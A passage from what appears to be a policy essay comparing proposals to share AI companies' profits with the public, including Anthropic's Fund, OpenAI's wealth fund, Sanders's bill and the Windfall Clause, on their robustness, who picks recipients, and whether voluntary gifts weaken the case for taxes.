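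| Altman's 2021 tax | Large companies and landowners | Yes | The law, which would include every adult citizen | $13,500 per adult a year |
| Amodei's taxes | AI companies or investors | Yes | Congress | At least $40 billion a year from 10 points of extra tax on four companies |
| OpenAI's wealth fund | Shareholders of companies that take part | Probably not | The government, with payments to all citizens | $62.5 billion from OpenAI, or $7 per resident a year |
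| Sanders's bill | AI companies' shareholders | Yes | Congress | $7 trillion, or $1,020 per resident a year |
| Musk's gift | Musk | No | Musk | $11 billion, or $150 per child once |

The Fund's size is more realistic than Altman's $13,500 because Anthropic has transferred its shares to the Fund, subject to stockholder approval, while Altman's figure depends on a tax that no legislature has adopted.

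The plans also differ in what would happen if one company failed. If Anthropic's shares became worthless, the Fund would have only the money from shares it had already sold. Musk's gift has the same weakness, but each child would lose only one share.

A tax on many companies would hold up much better if Anthropic failed. If Anthropic's customers moved to Google, the government would collect less from Anthropic and more from Google. Sanders's fund would also survive. When he introduced the bill, half of Anthropic was worth about $480 billion, or 7% of the fund's $7 trillion. Losing all of it would have reduced the yearly payment by about $70. A crash across the AI industry would do far more damage, because his fund would own little besides AI companies.

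OpenAI's proposal offers more protection because its national fund would invest in both AI companies and other businesses that use AI. Those other businesses could gain if competition made AI very cheap.

The Windfall Clause would bind only the companies that signed it, so if ten companies signed and an eleventh earned the enormous profits, the public would get nothing. A tax would cover all eleven, though *Democratising AI* (2023) describes the Clause as a "middle-ground approach" for cases where taxes cannot capture enough of those profits.

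### Who should choose the recipients?

Critics of private giving object to a company deciding which members of the public deserve help. Anthropic could, for example, pay unemployed programmers in California and give nothing to call-centre workers in Ohio, who could not vote out the people who made that decision.

This matters more for the Fund than for an ordinary corporate charity. A supermarket that gives to a children's hospital usually has nothing to do with why the children are ill. Anthropic's products may be part of the reason people lose their jobs, and the company has a commercial interest in how the public sees those losses. It might prefer to help workers whose stories would get sympathetic news coverage, or those whose former employers are not its customers.

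O'Keefe and colleagues thought that whoever distributes windfall profits should be accountable and spend the money in a way people consider fair. They also wanted AI companies to be comfortable enough with the arrangements to sign up. The Fund does well on company comfort because Anthropic controls it, but it does badly on accountability.

Elected governments have weaknesses too. American voters have little reason to pay people abroad, although a call-centre worker in Manila may be as likely to lose a job to an American AI model as one in Ohio. O'Keefe and colleagues saw the freedom to give abroad as a main advantage of their Clause over most taxes, and the Fund has the same freedom. Cash also tends to do more good per dollar in poor countries. The case for letting a company choose who gets the money is strongest for people whom no US government is likely to help.

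Putting the government in charge would also concentrate power. Sanders's commission would hold half the votes in every large American AI company, and one president could appoint most of its members. The bill bars the commission from using those votes to coordinate competitors, but it would still be one of the most powerful bodies in the economy. Amodei wrote in June that AI could not safely "be fully entrusted to either governments or companies", and that each needed checks on its power.

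That is a good reason to limit both Sanders's commission and Anthropic's control of the Fund. Paying people does not require the votes that come with shares. A government could hold non-voting stock, much like the Class N shares in the Fund, and still give everyone an equal payment. An equal payment also leaves officials very little to decide, which is an advantage of a UBI whether Sanders's commission or Anthropic is in control.

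If Anthropic wants to pay particular groups, it could let other people help choose them. It wrote in its framework that its proposals "will be stronger if workers help shape them" and promised to consult workers and unions. It could, for example, ask a randomly selected panel of citizens to set the rules for who qualifies, and agree in advance to follow them. The Fund's legal form would allow this.

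### Do voluntary gifts weaken the case for taxes?

Voluntary gifts could make taxes less likely by making them seem less necessary. Fortune (2026) reported in April that critics saw OpenAI's policy ideas as a cover for "regulatory nihilism". Tech Policy Press complained that OpenAI's wealth fund relied on "vague mechanisms", while the paper proposing it asked for subsidies and faster construction of energy infrastructure for AI.

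Some evidence suggests that companies can discourage regulation in this way. In experiments reported in *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* (Malhotra, Monin and Tomz, 2019), American voters, environmental activists and government officials all became less interested in strict environmental laws after learning that companies had taken modest voluntary steps. The effect was strongest when every company in an industry took part. Environmental laws are different from taxes on AI, but the result suggests that Altman's plan for all the big AI companies to donate stock could do more to prevent a tax than Anthropic's Fund alone.

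A company that has given away shares could also ask for credit against a later tax. O'Keefe and colleagues suggested that companies might be released from the Clause if it and taxes together became too heavy. That would reduce the gift, but the public would still get the tax. The danger is that Congress might instead lower the tax because of the gift. The public would then have exchanged money that its representatives control for money that Anthropic controls.

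Anthropic has not used the Fund to argue against taxes. It wrote in June that "voluntary action isn't a substitute for a government response" that treats companies equally, though it was discussing how employers use AI and had not yet announced the Fund. Amodei also wrote that Anthropic would put substantial money behind its policy proposals. The company has a self-interested reason to mean what it says, because a gift dilutes only its own shareholders, while a tax would also apply to its competitors.

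But Amodei's support for taxes has cost Anthropic nothing so far. The tax he supports is easy to support because it has no stated rate and would pay for a UBI only after demand for workers had collapsed. He would be much more convincing if he supported a specific tax that would reduce Anthropic's profits next year.

Defenders of voluntary plans argue that companies can act while legislatures debate. O'Keefe and colleagues wrote that their Clause "depends only on convincing individual firms, not political majorities", and hoped that promoting it would lead people to consider other solutions, including taxes. Noema's *OpenAI Proposes A ‘Social Contract’ For The Intelligence Age* warned readers to expect self-interest from technology companies, but described OpenAI's paper as more comprehensive than anything public institutions had produced.

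The Fund's advantage in speed is smaller than it seems. Anthropic set it up within months of first calling for new policies, while Sanders's bill is about to expire. But Anthropic has not announced any payments from the Fund, and Congress can move quickly in an emergency. In March 2020, it approved pandemic payments of up to $1,200 for most American adults. The first arrived about two weeks later, and the payments totaled roughly $270 billion, around two and a half times the value of the Fund. If AI suddenly put millions of people out of work, the government could reach them sooner than a company that had never paid the public.

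A company is more useful before an emergency, because it can try methods that a legislature would not yet pay for. Daniela Amodei made this case for Anthropic's Claude Corps programme in June, when she told Fortune she hoped others, "whether that's public or private", would learn from it and build on it. The Fund could test wage insurance in the same way, by offering it to workers in a few cities and comparing them with workers elsewhere. At $15,000 a year each, insuring 10,000 people for three years would cost $450 million. That is more than twice the size of Anthropic's $200 million research fund, but about a tenth of what the Fund could spend in one year.

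Such a trial would be most useful to a government that had the money to copy it. If employment fell by 2%, 3.3 million workers would lose their jobs, and paying each of them $15,000 a year would cost about $49 billion, eleven times the Fund's yearly spending. Even if the trial were very successful, extending the payments to most of the people they could help would require taxes or a similar source of money.
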